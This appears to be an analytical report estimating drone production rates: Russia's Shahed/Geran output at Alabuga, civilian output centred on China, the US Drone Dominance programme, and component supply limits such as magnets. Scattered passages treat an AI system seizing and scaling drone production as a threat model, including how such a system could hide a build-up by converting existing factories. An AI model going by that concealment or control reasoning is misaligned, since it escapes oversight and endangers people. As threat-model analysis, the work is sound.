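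Decoys have made launch counts much harder to interpret since the summer of 2024. In March 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of the drones launched each day were real Shaheds, and called the number "extremely uncertain". The share has since risen. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which Ukraine classed 3,065 (60 per cent) as strike drones. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung put the share at around 63 per cent in early 2026, and the Institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives 4,335 strike drones out of 6,583 launches in April (66 per cent).

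The distinction between attack drones and decoys matters even more for cost than for numbers. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that Russia planned to make about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. It gives the price of a Gerbera, the most common decoy, as $2,000 to $3,000, and the price of a Shahed as $50,000 to $70,000. Decoys would make up 45 per cent of the planned drones but, at those prices, only about 3 per cent of the total cost.

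Stockpiling can also make launch counts differ from production. Russia launched an average of 203 drones a day in July 2025 and 75 a day in early August, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The institute suggested that Ukrainian strikes on component makers, supply problems or preparations for a large attack might explain the drop. Using launches to estimate output would have shown Russian production falling by almost two-thirds within weeks.

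Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, estimated Russia's reserve at about 6,200 Gerans in August 2026 (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*) and gave the same number in October (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*). If the reserve really was unchanged, Russia was launching drones about as fast as it made them, so launches in those months were a good measure of output. But HUR may simply have repeated its August estimate.

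Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, believes the reserve is small. UNN's *Russia produces up to 3,000 jet-powered "Shaheds" every month* quotes him as saying that production dates on wreckage show drones attacking within a week of leaving the factory. CSIS describes one such case, a Geran shot down on 15 October 2025 with a satellite receiver installed on 8 October. A reserve of 6,200 would be about a month's output of strike drones, so if Russia launched its oldest drones first, they should be about a month old at launch. A reserve that large is consistent with the production dates only if Russia sets it aside and launches new drones straight from the factory.

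### Official claims about output

Intelligence agencies have information that outsiders lack, but they seldom explain how they reach their estimates. In September 2025 HUR's spokesman, Andriy Yusov, said that Russia could make up to 2,700 Geran-2 drones a month, not counting decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 strike drones per month*. News reports often cite this as production, but "can" and "up to" describe capacity. Aris gives 170 to 190 Gerans a day for mid-2025, or 5,100 to 5,700 a month. That is about twice Yusov's figure, and it very probably includes decoys.

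HUR, like Ukraine's General Staff, has a reason to emphasise the threat, but the launch counts broadly support its 2025 estimate. Russia launched 3,065 strike drones that December, slightly more than HUR's capacity figure from three months earlier. Over a long enough period, Russia cannot launch more drones than it makes or imports. It launched 4,335 in April 2026, so it was probably making around 4,000 a month that spring, unless it was drawing down a reserve.

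The plant's own claims are less useful. RNZ (2025) reported that a July 2025 Russian state television broadcast from inside Alabuga suggested a full shift from Iranian franchise to local production. An employee said in the broadcast that the plant could make up to a thousand drones per shift. One shift a day at that rate would produce 30,000 a month, eleven times HUR's estimate and more than half of all the drones Russia launched that year. Perhaps he meant the peak speed of one stage of assembly. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that the plant was on track to make nine times as many aircraft as in 2024, or about 42,000 a year if the 2024 figure was 4,700.

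Repetition can also make an uncertain figure look like an independent finding. In March 2026 Bermudez and colleagues wrote that Alabuga was "reportedly" making more than 5,500 drones a month, and cautioned that satellite images alone could not confirm production rates. In September, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* called this figure their think tank's estimate of the plant's reported capacity. The article also cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia planned to make as many as 11,000 attack drones in August. In October HUR put total output at about 10,000 a month, including decoys and reconnaissance drones, so the August plan almost certainly included decoys.

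### The figures since 2023

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 256 a month | Drones credited to Alabuga | Launch counts | Albright and colleagues |
| July 2023–July 2024 | over 2,500 | Garpiyas made by Kupol | Leaked papers and intelligence | Reuters |
| January–August 2024 | about 4,700 a year | Drones credited to Alabuga, probably including Kupol's | Launch counts | Albright and colleagues |
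| 2025 | over 6,000 | Garpiyas under contract | Leaked document | Reuters |
| September 2025 | up to 2,700 a month | Geran-2 capacity | Intelligence statement | Ukrinform |
| December 2025 | 3,065 | Strike drones launched | Launch counts | Anokhin |
| April 2026 | 4,335 | Strike drones launched | Launch counts | Institute for Science and International Security |
| 2026 | about 110,000 | Planned output, including 50,000 decoys | Reported plan | Frontliner |
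| October 2026 | about 4,000 a month | Jet-powered drones made | Intelligence statement | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 a month | Geran-2 drones made | Intelligence statement | The New Voice of Ukraine |

Other estimates for autumn 2026 are similar. Beskrestnov estimates up to 3,000 jet-powered Shaheds a month, plus about 700 of the larger Geran-5. UA.News' *China Is Helping Russia Boost Production of Gasoline-Powered "Shaheds"* cites the analyst and serviceman Ivan Kirichevsky, who estimates more than 3,500 jet-powered drones and more than 3,000 with piston engines, a total of more than 6,500 a month. HUR's figures add up to about 6,000 strike drones a month. Beskrestnov gives no figure for piston models, but his total would be about 5,700 with HUR's figure or 6,700 with Kirichevsky's. All three estimates come from Ukrainian officials or servicemen, who may share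 the same intelligence.

The most common estimate of Russia's growth rate compares the 2024 figure of 4,700 a year, or about 390 a month, with HUR's figure of 2,700 a month for September 2025. The increase is 6.9-fold, or 2.8 doublings. About 16 months separate the middle of the first period from the second date, so the doubling time is about six months.

That calculation compares launches at the start of the period with factory capacity at the end. Launches would understate production if Russia was storing drones in 2024, and capacity would overstate it if the factories were not running at full capacity. Both errors would make growth look faster than it was. Using launches for both dates avoids the second error. Russia launched about 393 drones a month from January to July 2024, when it used few decoys, and 3,065 strike drones in December 2025. That gives a doubling time of just under seven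 months, close to the simpler estimate.

Annual launch totals exaggerate growth because they include decoys. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way drones in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024, according to a British defence ministry count reported in Ukrinform's *British intelligence*. slovoproslovo.info's *Russia carried out record scale air attacks on Ukraine in 2025*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, gives over 54,000 and calls them all attack drones. A fivefold rise implies a doubling time of 5.2 months. If all the 2024 drones carried warheads but only 60 per cent of the 2025 drones did, the number of armed drones would have tripled, a doubling time of 7.6 months.

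Growth then slowed. HUR's figures rose from 2,700 a month in September 2025 to 6,000 in October 2026, a doubling time of about 11 months. Launches of strike drones between December 2025 and April 2026 imply a doubling time of about eight months, but four months is a short period and winter weather may have lowered the December figure.

*Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could add 28,000 airframes a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. Those numbers imply a baseline of about 36,000 drones a year, or 3,000 a month. That is close to HUR's estimate for late 2025 but half its estimate for October 2026, so the planners may have started from older figures. Even if they were counting from 2026, a 78 per cent rise over three years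 means output doubles about every three and a half years. Assembly can apparently expand much faster than the supply of the materials it depends on.

### Output during a redesign

For about three years Russia changed the Geran's electronics, warheads and engines while keeping the Iranian airframe. CSIS reports that the drone's satellite antennas went from four elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025, and antennas with more elements resist jamming better. In November 2023 a Geran appeared with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the device, and by the end of the year it was inside the body. Launches of strike drones rose roughly eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, so these changes did not prevent rapid growth. Workers could attach a new module without rebuilding the airframe production line.

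Jet engines required much deeper changes. Russia's first domestic jet model, the Geran-3, put a Chinese turbojet in the old airframe, which was too weak for high-speed flight. The Geran-4 has a reinforced airframe, and the Geran-5 looks more like a cruise missile. CSIS reports that Russia had to overhaul its production lines to build them in quantity and cut back attack drone production while doing so. Launches also fell in the summer of 2026. Militarnyi's *OSINT* relays a forecast of over 7,000 launches for May, but by July, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Russia was using fewer drones and relying more on the Geran-4. Stockpiling for the winter may explain part of the fall.

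The disruption was fairly short. HUR estimated in August that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month and had stopped making the Geran-3, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. In October, HUR put the monthly figure at 4,000. Geran-2 output was down to 2,000 a month, from a capacity of up to 2,700 a month a year earlier, which suggests that some of its workers and factory space were moved to the new models.

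UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* puts the transition from the first experimental jet drones to mass production at about two and a half years. An Iranian-made jet Shahed appeared in Ukraine in January 2024. About a year later, HUR reported that Russia was setting up its own production line. Russia first used Geran-3 drones in numbers on 30 July 2025, when at least eight flew in an attack. Mass production then followed in about a year.

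Buying the engines abroad made that possible. HUR's deputy chief, Vadym Skibitskyi, said that Russia depends entirely on Chinese turbojets for both new models, at $35,000 to $40,000 each. For 4,000 drones a month, the engines would cost $140 million to $160 million a month. At Frontliner's prices, a jet engine costs more than half as much as a complete Geran-2, so the industrial effort behind Russian drones has probably grown faster than the number of drones.

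### Fire Point

Fire Point, Ukraine's best-known maker of long-range attack drones, says it builds about 200 a day. That is about 6,000 a month, the same as HUR's October estimate for all of Russia's Geran strike drones. It would also be two-thirds of the 300 a day that Militarnyi gave as Ukraine's average output of long-range drones in August 2026. That comparison makes the claim plausible, but the figure is the company's own and may describe capacity rather than output.

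If the figure is roughly right, Ukraine reached Russia's scale by a very different route. Alabuga began with a foreign licence, Iranian kits and advisers, and a state order for thousands of drones. Fire Point developed its own aircraft and competes with other Ukrainian makers for orders. Comparing drone counts also ignores differences in range, warhead and engine. Russia's jet-powered models cost more and need more specialised parts than propeller drones of similar size.

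### How visible a drone factory is

Satellite images showed the buildings at Alabuga long before they were publicly linked to drone production. Bermudez and colleagues found that work on two halls of 38,000 square metres each had begun by March 2021, as part of an earlier project. The shells were largely complete by April 2022, months before the deal with Iran. The White House publicly linked the halls to Shahed production in 2023. According to Albright, Burkhard and Cheng's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, internal documents then confirmed the location and supplied floor plans.

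Once researchers knew what the halls were for, they could learn more from small details in satellite images. In an image from 27 November 2023, thick snow covered every visible roof except those of the two drone buildings, where heat from inside had probably melted it. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, used leaked papers to identify a third building as an engine plant, and took the more than 200 cars parked outside in August 2024 as a sign that production had started. They did not see the heat and fumes a foundry would produce, and suggested that another firm might be supplying the forged parts. These observations indicate activity at the plant but not how many engines it made.

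The images date construction unusually well. The table below uses the three additional sites for which Bermudez and colleagues estimate both when building began and when work started inside.

| Site | Floor area | Construction began | Exterior complete | In operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility 5 | 38,500 m² | August 2022 | April 2023 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Facility 11 | 52,200 m² | February 2023 | September 2023 | June 2024 | 16 months |
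| Facility 6 | 21,000 m² | November 2023 | October 2024 | August 2025 | 21 months |

The building shells took 7 to 11 months to put up, and it was another 9 to 12 months before the buildings were in use. Some of that second period probably went on installing equipment and training workers, and some may have been spent waiting for demand. In an AI-directed build-up, better planning could shorten the second period, but only if the machines and staff were ready.

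Floor area is a poor guide to output. By late 2025 the production and support buildings with published areas, excluding a group of warehouses still under construction, covered about 252,000 square metres, 3.3 times the area of the original two halls. Alabuga is credited with making 256 drones a month in 2023, and Russia launched about 3,000 strike drones in December 2025, some of them made by Kupol. Scaling the 2023 figure by floor area would have underestimated later output several times over. One of the original halls was only partly devoted to Shaheds at first, and Alabuga increasingly bought components from other firms.

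The plant is still expanding. Kyiv Post reports that the site grew by 340 hectares, and Volny's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou* dates that growth to between May 2025 and May 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports an expansion to more than 1,000 hectares, including warehouses and transport. Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026) reports five more production halls in September 2026. According to Volny, the number of defensive positions around the site rose from 19 in February to 33 in October. These reports do not establish what the new halls will make. TWZ's *Russia Is Expanding Its Long Range Strike Drone Network* estimates that Alabuga could make more than 50,000 drones in 2026, but construction images alone cannot confirm that.

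Kupol's factory was much harder to find because the company had converted an old cement works it had owned since 2020. Reuters reported on the factory in September 2024, more than a year after production began. Its journalists identified the building by matching the beams in a Telegram video with older photographs of the interior, then confirmed the location with street views and satellite images. Bermudez and colleagues think Russia may convert or build another plant elsewhere for future drones. A state or an AI system that wanted to hide a build-up would have good reason to convert an existing factory, since the outside may change very little when the product does.

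## Peacetime industry: DJI, China and the United States

Ukraine and Russia built their drone industries during the war, and each had one dominant customer. Most other drones come from a civilian industry centred on China, which makes camera drones for hobbyists and film crews, spraying drones for farms, and parts that other makers assemble. To get many drones quickly, a government or an AI system would probably try to redirect this industry before building a new one. How much this would yield depends on how many drones the industry makes and how closely they resemble the ones armies use, both of which are hard to establish.

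### DJI

DJI (Da-Jiang Innovations), based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker. It is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish the accounts required of listed companies, and firm figures for its output are scarce. Some of the clearest come from its farm-drone division, DJI Agriculture. Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025) reports that by 18 November the division had shipped more than 200,000 drones worldwide that year, and that over 320,000 were operating in China. In April 2026 DJI Agriculture (2026) announced that more than 600,000 of its drones were deployed in over 100 countries and regions.

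An older figure provides a check on these numbers. In *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Tollast (2025) cites DJI's claim that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use in late 2024, and cautions against taking it at face value. Adding the 200,000 shipped in 2025 gives 600,000, which matches the latest claim. But farm drones crash and wear out, so 600,000 could be in use only if farmers had lost or retired almost none. "In use" and "deployed" therefore probably mean something close to "ever sold". The shipment figure may still be right, although DJI is the source of all three numbers.

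DJI presumably sells many more camera drones than farm drones, but market shares don't show how many. Tollast puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones at about 80 per cent, counting components as well as complete aircraft. The Drone Girl's *DJI still dominates the 2025 drone market* (2025) reports that DJI made 83.48 per cent of the drones detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025 by Dedrone, which sells drone-detection equipment. This is a share of sightings rather than sales, so a camera drone that flies every day can be counted a hundred times, while an FPV drone is usually counted once at most.

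### World output

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, while a press figure for China alone is about 2 million a year. If both were right, most drones would be made outside China, even though China dominates the market.

Ukraine made at least 4 million drones in 2025, and estimates for Russia run from 1.2 million to over 4 million. Adding 2 million for China gives 7 to 10 million, which leaves 6 to 9 million with no obvious maker. American and Taiwanese production is far too small to account for them. According to Tollast, three leading American firms were together making about 48,000 multirotor drones a year in July 2025, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000 tactical drones that year.

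The lower figure also looks doubtful as a measure of China's total drone production. Ukraine alone imported nearly 600,000 light Chinese drones in 2024, by OSW's count, and DJI shipped over 200,000 farm drones in 2025. Together these would be about 40 per cent of a 2 million total, without including camera drones sold to hobbyists in China, Europe or America. The two counts are from different years, but the gap is too small to make the figure plausible.

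A difference in definitions could explain most of the gap:

- **Toys.** Palm-sized quadcopters for children fly on the same principle as larger drones and sell in large numbers. A count that includes them could be several times as high as one that starts at camera drones.
- **Registered aircraft.** A national registry lists the drones that owners have declared in one country. It leaves out exports, unsold stock and often the lightest models, and it counts a fleet built up over years. Someone who reads a registry of 2 million drones as 2 million a year has confused a stock with a flow.
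- **Export value.** Customs data record what shipments are worth, and analysts sometimes divide the value by a typical price to estimate units. A hypothetical $1 billion of exports would be 2 million drones at $500 each, or 20 million toys at $50.
- **Kits.** If a Chinese firm exports the parts of an FPV drone and a Ukrainian workshop assembles them, China has exported components and Ukraine has made a drone.

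The last of these also helps reconcile the 16 million with China's 80 per cent share. If Ukraine and Russia made between a third and a half of the world's drones in 2025, China cannot have made 80 per cent of the finished units. It could still have taken 80 per cent of the market by value, or supplied parts for most of the drones that other countries assembled. The 16 million is more believable as a count of everything called a drone, and 2 million may be fair for some narrower class.

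The war accounts for much of the recent growth in world drone output. Denain and Rivière find that output doubled about every 33 months between 2022 and 2025, which implies roughly 7.5 million drones in 2022. Ukraine contributed nearly half of the increase. Without Ukraine, output would have doubled about every 53 months, and subtracting another 2 million drones for Russia lengthens that to about seven years. These results depend on the 2022 figure, which is only a point on a fitted trend, but they suggest that the civilian industry was growing slowly. It probably could have grown faster had hobbyists and farmers wanted more drones. Peacetime growth therefore shows how quickly demand rose, and gives little idea of how fast the factories could expand if a government paid them to.

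### How much a military buyer could redirect

Camera drones and FPV drones use many of the same kinds of parts but serve different purposes. A camera drone has to hover steadily, keep its picture level and survive hundreds of flights by an owner with little training. According to Sacra, an investment research site, DJI designs the whole system itself, both hardware and software, whereas rivals assemble parts from other companies. DJI's approach suits long production runs of one model. An FPV drone has to be fast, agile and cheap enough to lose on its first flight. Tollast describes Ukrainian designs as highly flexible and often modular, which lets makers adapt them for attack, reconnaissance, radio relay or carrying supplies, and work around jamming and shortages.

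Converting a DJI assembly line to FPV drones would therefore require a new design, new software and new tooling, and the resulting drones would be harder to modify than those a Ukrainian workshop makes. Military buyers have less reason to convert the line because camera drones are already useful for reconnaissance at the front. Ukraine's imports show that an army can absorb hundreds of thousands of unmodified camera drones a year.

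Farm drones are a less obvious reserve. They carry heavy loads on repeated flights, which makes them closer to the bomber drones that both armies fly than to FPV drones. The largest of DJI's new models can transport farm supplies as well as spray crops. DJI's 200,000 farm drones a year are few next to Ukraine's millions of drones, but each can fly many times.

The parts factories are probably easier to redirect than the assembly lines. Interceptor drones often use the same motors as ordinary multirotor drones. Tollast notes that investigators have found FPV cameras on Geran-2 drones and, in Russia's fixed-wing Molniya, a processor common in FPV flight controllers. In *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*, Roger Wicker, who chairs the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, argues that commercial and military drones rely on largely the same suppliers. He was making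 a case for supporting American drone firms, but the parts found in Russian drones are consistent with his claim.

Subtracting Ukrainian and Russian output from 16 million leaves 8 to 11 million drones a year made elsewhere, mostly in China. That is a generous upper limit on the finished civilian drones a military buyer could take over, because it may include toys that can't carry a payload. The parts in these 8 to 11 million drones could be enough for a different number of FPV drones, depending on which parts work in both kinds.

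The buyer's identity matters at least as much. China's government could direct this industry towards its own forces, and Tollast describes the Chinese military as aggressively pursuing "dronisation", the spread of drones throughout its ground units. Any other buyer would need the government's consent, which it can withhold through export controls. An AI system's access to production would similarly depend on which country's drone company it controlled. A Chinese company would give it access to a mature industry, while an American one would give it a few thousand drones a month and lack some of the necessary parts.

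### The United States before 2026

The United States had money, engineers and a large military, but very few small drones. Its three leading makers were producing 48,000 a year in mid-2025, about as many as Ukraine made in four and a half days at that year's average rate. The US military ordered 10,000 FPV drones in 2025, and NATO members together bought only tens of thousands of multirotor drones through that year, according to Tollast.

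American drones were also expensive. The US Army's budget request for 2026 included packs of six FPV drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846 per pack. That is about $5,800 per drone, including its share of the equipment, compared with $300 to $400 for a Ukrainian one. An executive at an American firm told Tollast that without Chinese components the Ukrainian price would be hard to match unless production grew enormously, bringing greater economies of scale.

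The US drone industry was small partly because of government choices. US law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese-made electronics, including flight controllers, radios and cameras, and until 2025 the military placed few large orders with the makers of compliant drones.

### The Drone Dominance programme

In December 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to change this with a programme called Drone Dominance. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the original plan. The government would spend $1 billion over two years in four rounds called "Gauntlets". In each round soldiers would fly competing drones and the best makers would win orders. The government would buy 30,000 drones from 12 vendors at $5,000 each in the first round, and 150,000 from five vendors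 at $2,300 each in the last. The military would receive about 340,000 drones in total.

The target fell within weeks. Two officials who ran the programme told the Senate that the target was over 200,000 drones by January 2028, with a slightly larger budget of $1.1 billion (West and Metz, 2026, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*). The lower target makes the programme much less dependent on falling prices. Buying 340,000 drones with the original budget required an average price of about $2,900, whereas $1.1 billion would buy 200,000 at $5,500 each.

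The programme tests fairly directly what happens when a rich country suddenly offers to buy drones in bulk. The eleven winners of the first round were to deliver half of their orders within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. On 25 August 2026, after more than five months, the programme's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three companies had finished, and most of the others had delivered about half. The previous winter, Ukraine's armed forces were receiving about 13,400 interceptor drones every nine days.

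Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection, including all 2,000 from one of the three companies that had finished. The order total is uncertain too. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* quotes Travis Metz, one of the two officials, saying in June that the department had ordered 30,000 drones. The tracker listed only 20,000 at about that time, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and one prize-winning company had no contract. Perhaps officials counted money reserved for bonus orders. Neros Technologies, a California start-up, won a bonus order for 2,000 drones after delivering its first 2,400.

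Deliveries sped up over the summer. In June, Breaking Defense counted 2,400 drones shipped by Neros and 560 by all the other firms combined. The total reached 13,440 by late August, so the industry shipped roughly 3,700 to 5,700 a month in between, depending on the day in June when the tracker was read. Several firms had evidently spent the spring setting up production and delivered little until it was ready.

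| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 340,000 in two years | Original plan | Lopez |
| February 2026 | over 200,000 by January 2028 | Revised target | West and Metz |
| June 2026 | 20,000 | First-round orders on the public tracker | Breaking Defense |
| June 2026 | 2,960 | First-round drones shipped | Breaking Defense |
| 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | First-round orders on the public tracker | Roblin |
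| 25 August 2026 | 13,440 | First-round drones delivered, some not yet inspected | Roblin |

### Why deliveries were late

Roblin says the delays probably stem from a shortage of legally acceptable parts, such as sensors, motors, batteries, chips and navigation systems, rather than a lack of money or effort. This fits the fact that nearly every firm fell behind at once. West and Metz had already told the Senate in February that the first order might strain suppliers, and that the department would deal with the constraints once the order had revealed them.

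The two officials said the department did not expect to bar motors and batteries from China and other restricted countries until the second round. Shortages of compliant parts should therefore not have delayed the first round, unless companies were already switching suppliers to prepare for the second or other rules applied. Inexperience is another possible cause of the delays, since Neros, which finished first, was already making FPV drones in quantity for the Army.

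American drone makers had more orders than they could fill, whereas Ukraine's were short of money. Both industries had workers who could assemble an FPV drone, but only Ukraine's could order Chinese parts. An AI managing the American firms would have faced the same parts shortage, although it might have noticed the problem sooner and ordered parts earlier.

### The second round, and prices

The second round tested 23 drones from 19 companies in the late summer of 2026. According to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026), all 11 drones tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent had managed 10 in the first round. The department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that 14,000 of these were to come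 from Neros, nearly six times its first order, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Orders rose from 22,320 to 60,000 drones in about six months, doubling roughly every four months. That is faster than Ukraine's output grew in any year since 2023, but orders can grow as fast as a budget allows. At the summer's delivery rate, American firms would need 10 to 16 months to make 60,000 drones, and the programme starts a new round about every six months. To keep up, they would have to work two to three times as fast while meeting stricter rules about where their motors and batteries come from.

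Prices have fallen less than the plan assumed. Officials said the second-round drones were cheaper than the first-round ones, but Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* reports that the round was worth $300 million for 60,000 drones, or $5,000 each, which was the planned price in the first round. By June 2026 the department's target price for the end of the programme had risen from $2,300 to about $3,000.

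Lower prices are possible. The Marine Corps paid Neros $17 million for about 8,000 drones, or about $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, although the two contracts may include different equipment. Even this price is five to seven times the Ukrainian one, so Roblin's claim that American unit costs are approaching those in Russia and Ukraine is too generous.

### Tariffs and other government measures

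In August 2026 President Trump also imposed tariffs on imported drones and parts (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components*, 2026). A Commerce Department investigation into the imports' effect on national security had found that American makers could not meet the country's security needs. The rates are 100 per cent on the drones considered most sensitive, 25 per cent on smaller ones, and 15 per cent on drones and parts from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union (Free Press Journal, *Trump Imposes New US Tariffs On Drones, Components*).

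Tariffs give investors a reason to build American parts factories, but they also raise drone makers' costs until those factories open. They have increased the cost of parts from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are among the most likely replacements for Chinese suppliers. The tariff order delays duties on less sensitive components by 180 days, which leaves little time to build an American drone motor industry.

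Congress has been more careful about letting the government make drones itself. A senator recalled at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing that Congress had directed the Pentagon to assess the capacity of the small-drone industry. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 914* lets the Army set up SkyFoundry, its own drone programme, only after that assessment, and only if the Pentagon certifies that SkyFoundry will deliver drones at a competitive cost without harming commercial makers. A government at war would probably not wait for that certification.

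By November 2026 few of the new drones had reached forces in the Middle East. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports deliveries to US Central Command, which covers the region. Over 24,000 of the systems were equipment for stopping drones, and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

The same month, the programme tested reusable bomber drones for the first time, and six of the eight competing companies were Ukrainian. One of the other two, the American firm Swarm Defense, developed its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. AI could perhaps shorten development time, but the first-round winners had working designs in March and were still waiting for parts in August.

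## Parts and materials: teardowns and supply arithmetic

In 2026 American drone makers had orders and money but could not get enough legally acceptable parts. Such shortages can arise because the world makes too little of something or because one country controls who gets it. An AI planning a build-up can sometimes get around a supplier but not a worldwide shortage. To tell the two causes apart, analysts list the parts in a drone, calculate how many a given number of drones would need, and compare the totals with world output.

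### The component ceiling

A bill of materials lists the parts in a product, with the quantity and cost of each. Dividing the world's annual output of a part by the quantity in one drone gives that part's component ceiling, the number of drones a year that the whole supply would allow. A drone needs all of its parts, so the lowest ceiling sets the limit:

maximum drones a year = the smallest value of (world output of a part / quantity per drone)

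If the world made 40 million drone motors a year and each drone needed four, it could build at most 10 million drones a year, even with enough cameras for a billion.

Denain and Rivière collected world output figures for the parts in five kinds of robot, including drones. The table applies three of these figures to an FPV drone. The quantities per drone are rough assumptions: one camera, three MEMS sensors (tiny mechanical devices on chips that measure things like tilt and acceleration), and a 0.15 kilowatt-hour battery.

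| Part | World output a year | Assumed quantity per drone | Component ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 7 billion | 1 | 7 billion drones |
| MEMS sensors | 31 billion | 3 | about 10 billion drones |
| Batteries | 2 billion kWh | 0.15 kWh | about 13 billion drones |

All three ceilings are hundreds of times the 16 million drones that Denain and Rivière estimate the world made in 2025. But they are too high as forecasts, because they assume that drone makers could buy the entire supply, while phone and car makers would still be buying cameras and batteries. If drone makers got only 1 per cent of the world's batteries, the battery ceiling would fall from 13 billion drones to about 130 million.

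The ceilings are also too low in one respect, because they assume that nobody builds new factories. A better estimate would multiply current output by the share that drone makers could obtain and by the growth in supply over the period. Neither number is easy to find. The result also depends on how broadly the analyst defines a part. Most of the 7 billion cameras are probably phone modules, which wouldn't work in an FPV drone's video system without new electronics.

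### Where parts lists come from

Manufacturers rarely publish their bills of materials, so researchers have to reconstruct them. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by three US Marines, does this for three American drones to find out how the United States could make a million a year. The Marines contacted five manufacturers and interviewed the three that replied. The companies were reluctant to share parts lists or suppliers' names, so the Marines relied largely on published specifications and similar parts on the open market. They estimated the size of one drone's propellers from photographs, and identified some suppliers of Skydio, a large American drone maker, from labels on boxes in its factory.

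One study estimates that the parts and labour for a drone comparable to Skydio's X10 cost $9,796. It puts the market price of an X10 at almost $40,000, so parts and labour account for only about a quarter of the price. Software, development and profit probably make up much of the rest, but some of the guessed parts may be wrong. The X10 is a reconnaissance drone with an expensive camera, and the study's second drone takes off vertically and then flies on fixed wings. The parts lists for these drones are therefore better evidence about American suppliers than about what an FPV drone contains.

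### Magnets: a worked example

An FPV drone has four electric motors, one for each propeller. Each contains permanent magnets made of neodymium (a rare earth metal), iron and boron. Ferrite magnets are cheaper but much weaker, so a drone with ferrite motors would be heavier or less agile.

Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study by a Ukrainian research group and an association of arms manufacturers, gives a second-hand estimate of 300,000 tonnes for China's output of these magnets in 2024, and puts China's share of world output at over 80 per cent. These figures imply a world output of between 300,000 and 375,000 tonnes.

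The quantity of magnets per drone is harder to estimate. Tollast and Michael Dewhirst, a drone expert, estimated that all the drones Ukraine and NATO countries had announced plans to buy could require around 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027, but Tollast does not give the number of drones behind this estimate. At 10 million drones a year, the average would be about 58 grams per drone, and at 5 million, about 115 grams.

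Motor sizes provide a rough check. The number in a motor's name usually gives the size of its wound core, so a "2807" has a core 28 millimetres wide and 7 millimetres high. Gonzalez and colleagues name three sizes that Unusual Machines, an American supplier, makes for drones: 2207, 2807 and 3220. If the ring of magnets around the core is 1.5 to 2 millimetres thick, it would weigh roughly 7 grams in the smallest motor and 34 grams in the largest. Four motors would contain about 30 to 135 grams of magnet, so 60 grams is a reasonable middle figure.

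| FPV drones a year | Magnets at 60 g per drone | Share of world output | Magnets at 135 g per drone | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 600 tonnes | 0.16–0.2% | 1,350 tonnes | 0.36–0.45% |
| 100 million | 6,000 tonnes | 1.6–2% | 13,500 tonnes | 3.6–4.5% |

Even 100 million FPV drones a year would therefore take only a few per cent of the world's magnets. Other industries use far more. Tollast notes that one wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of magnets. At 500 kilograms, that would equal the magnets in about 8,000 drones.

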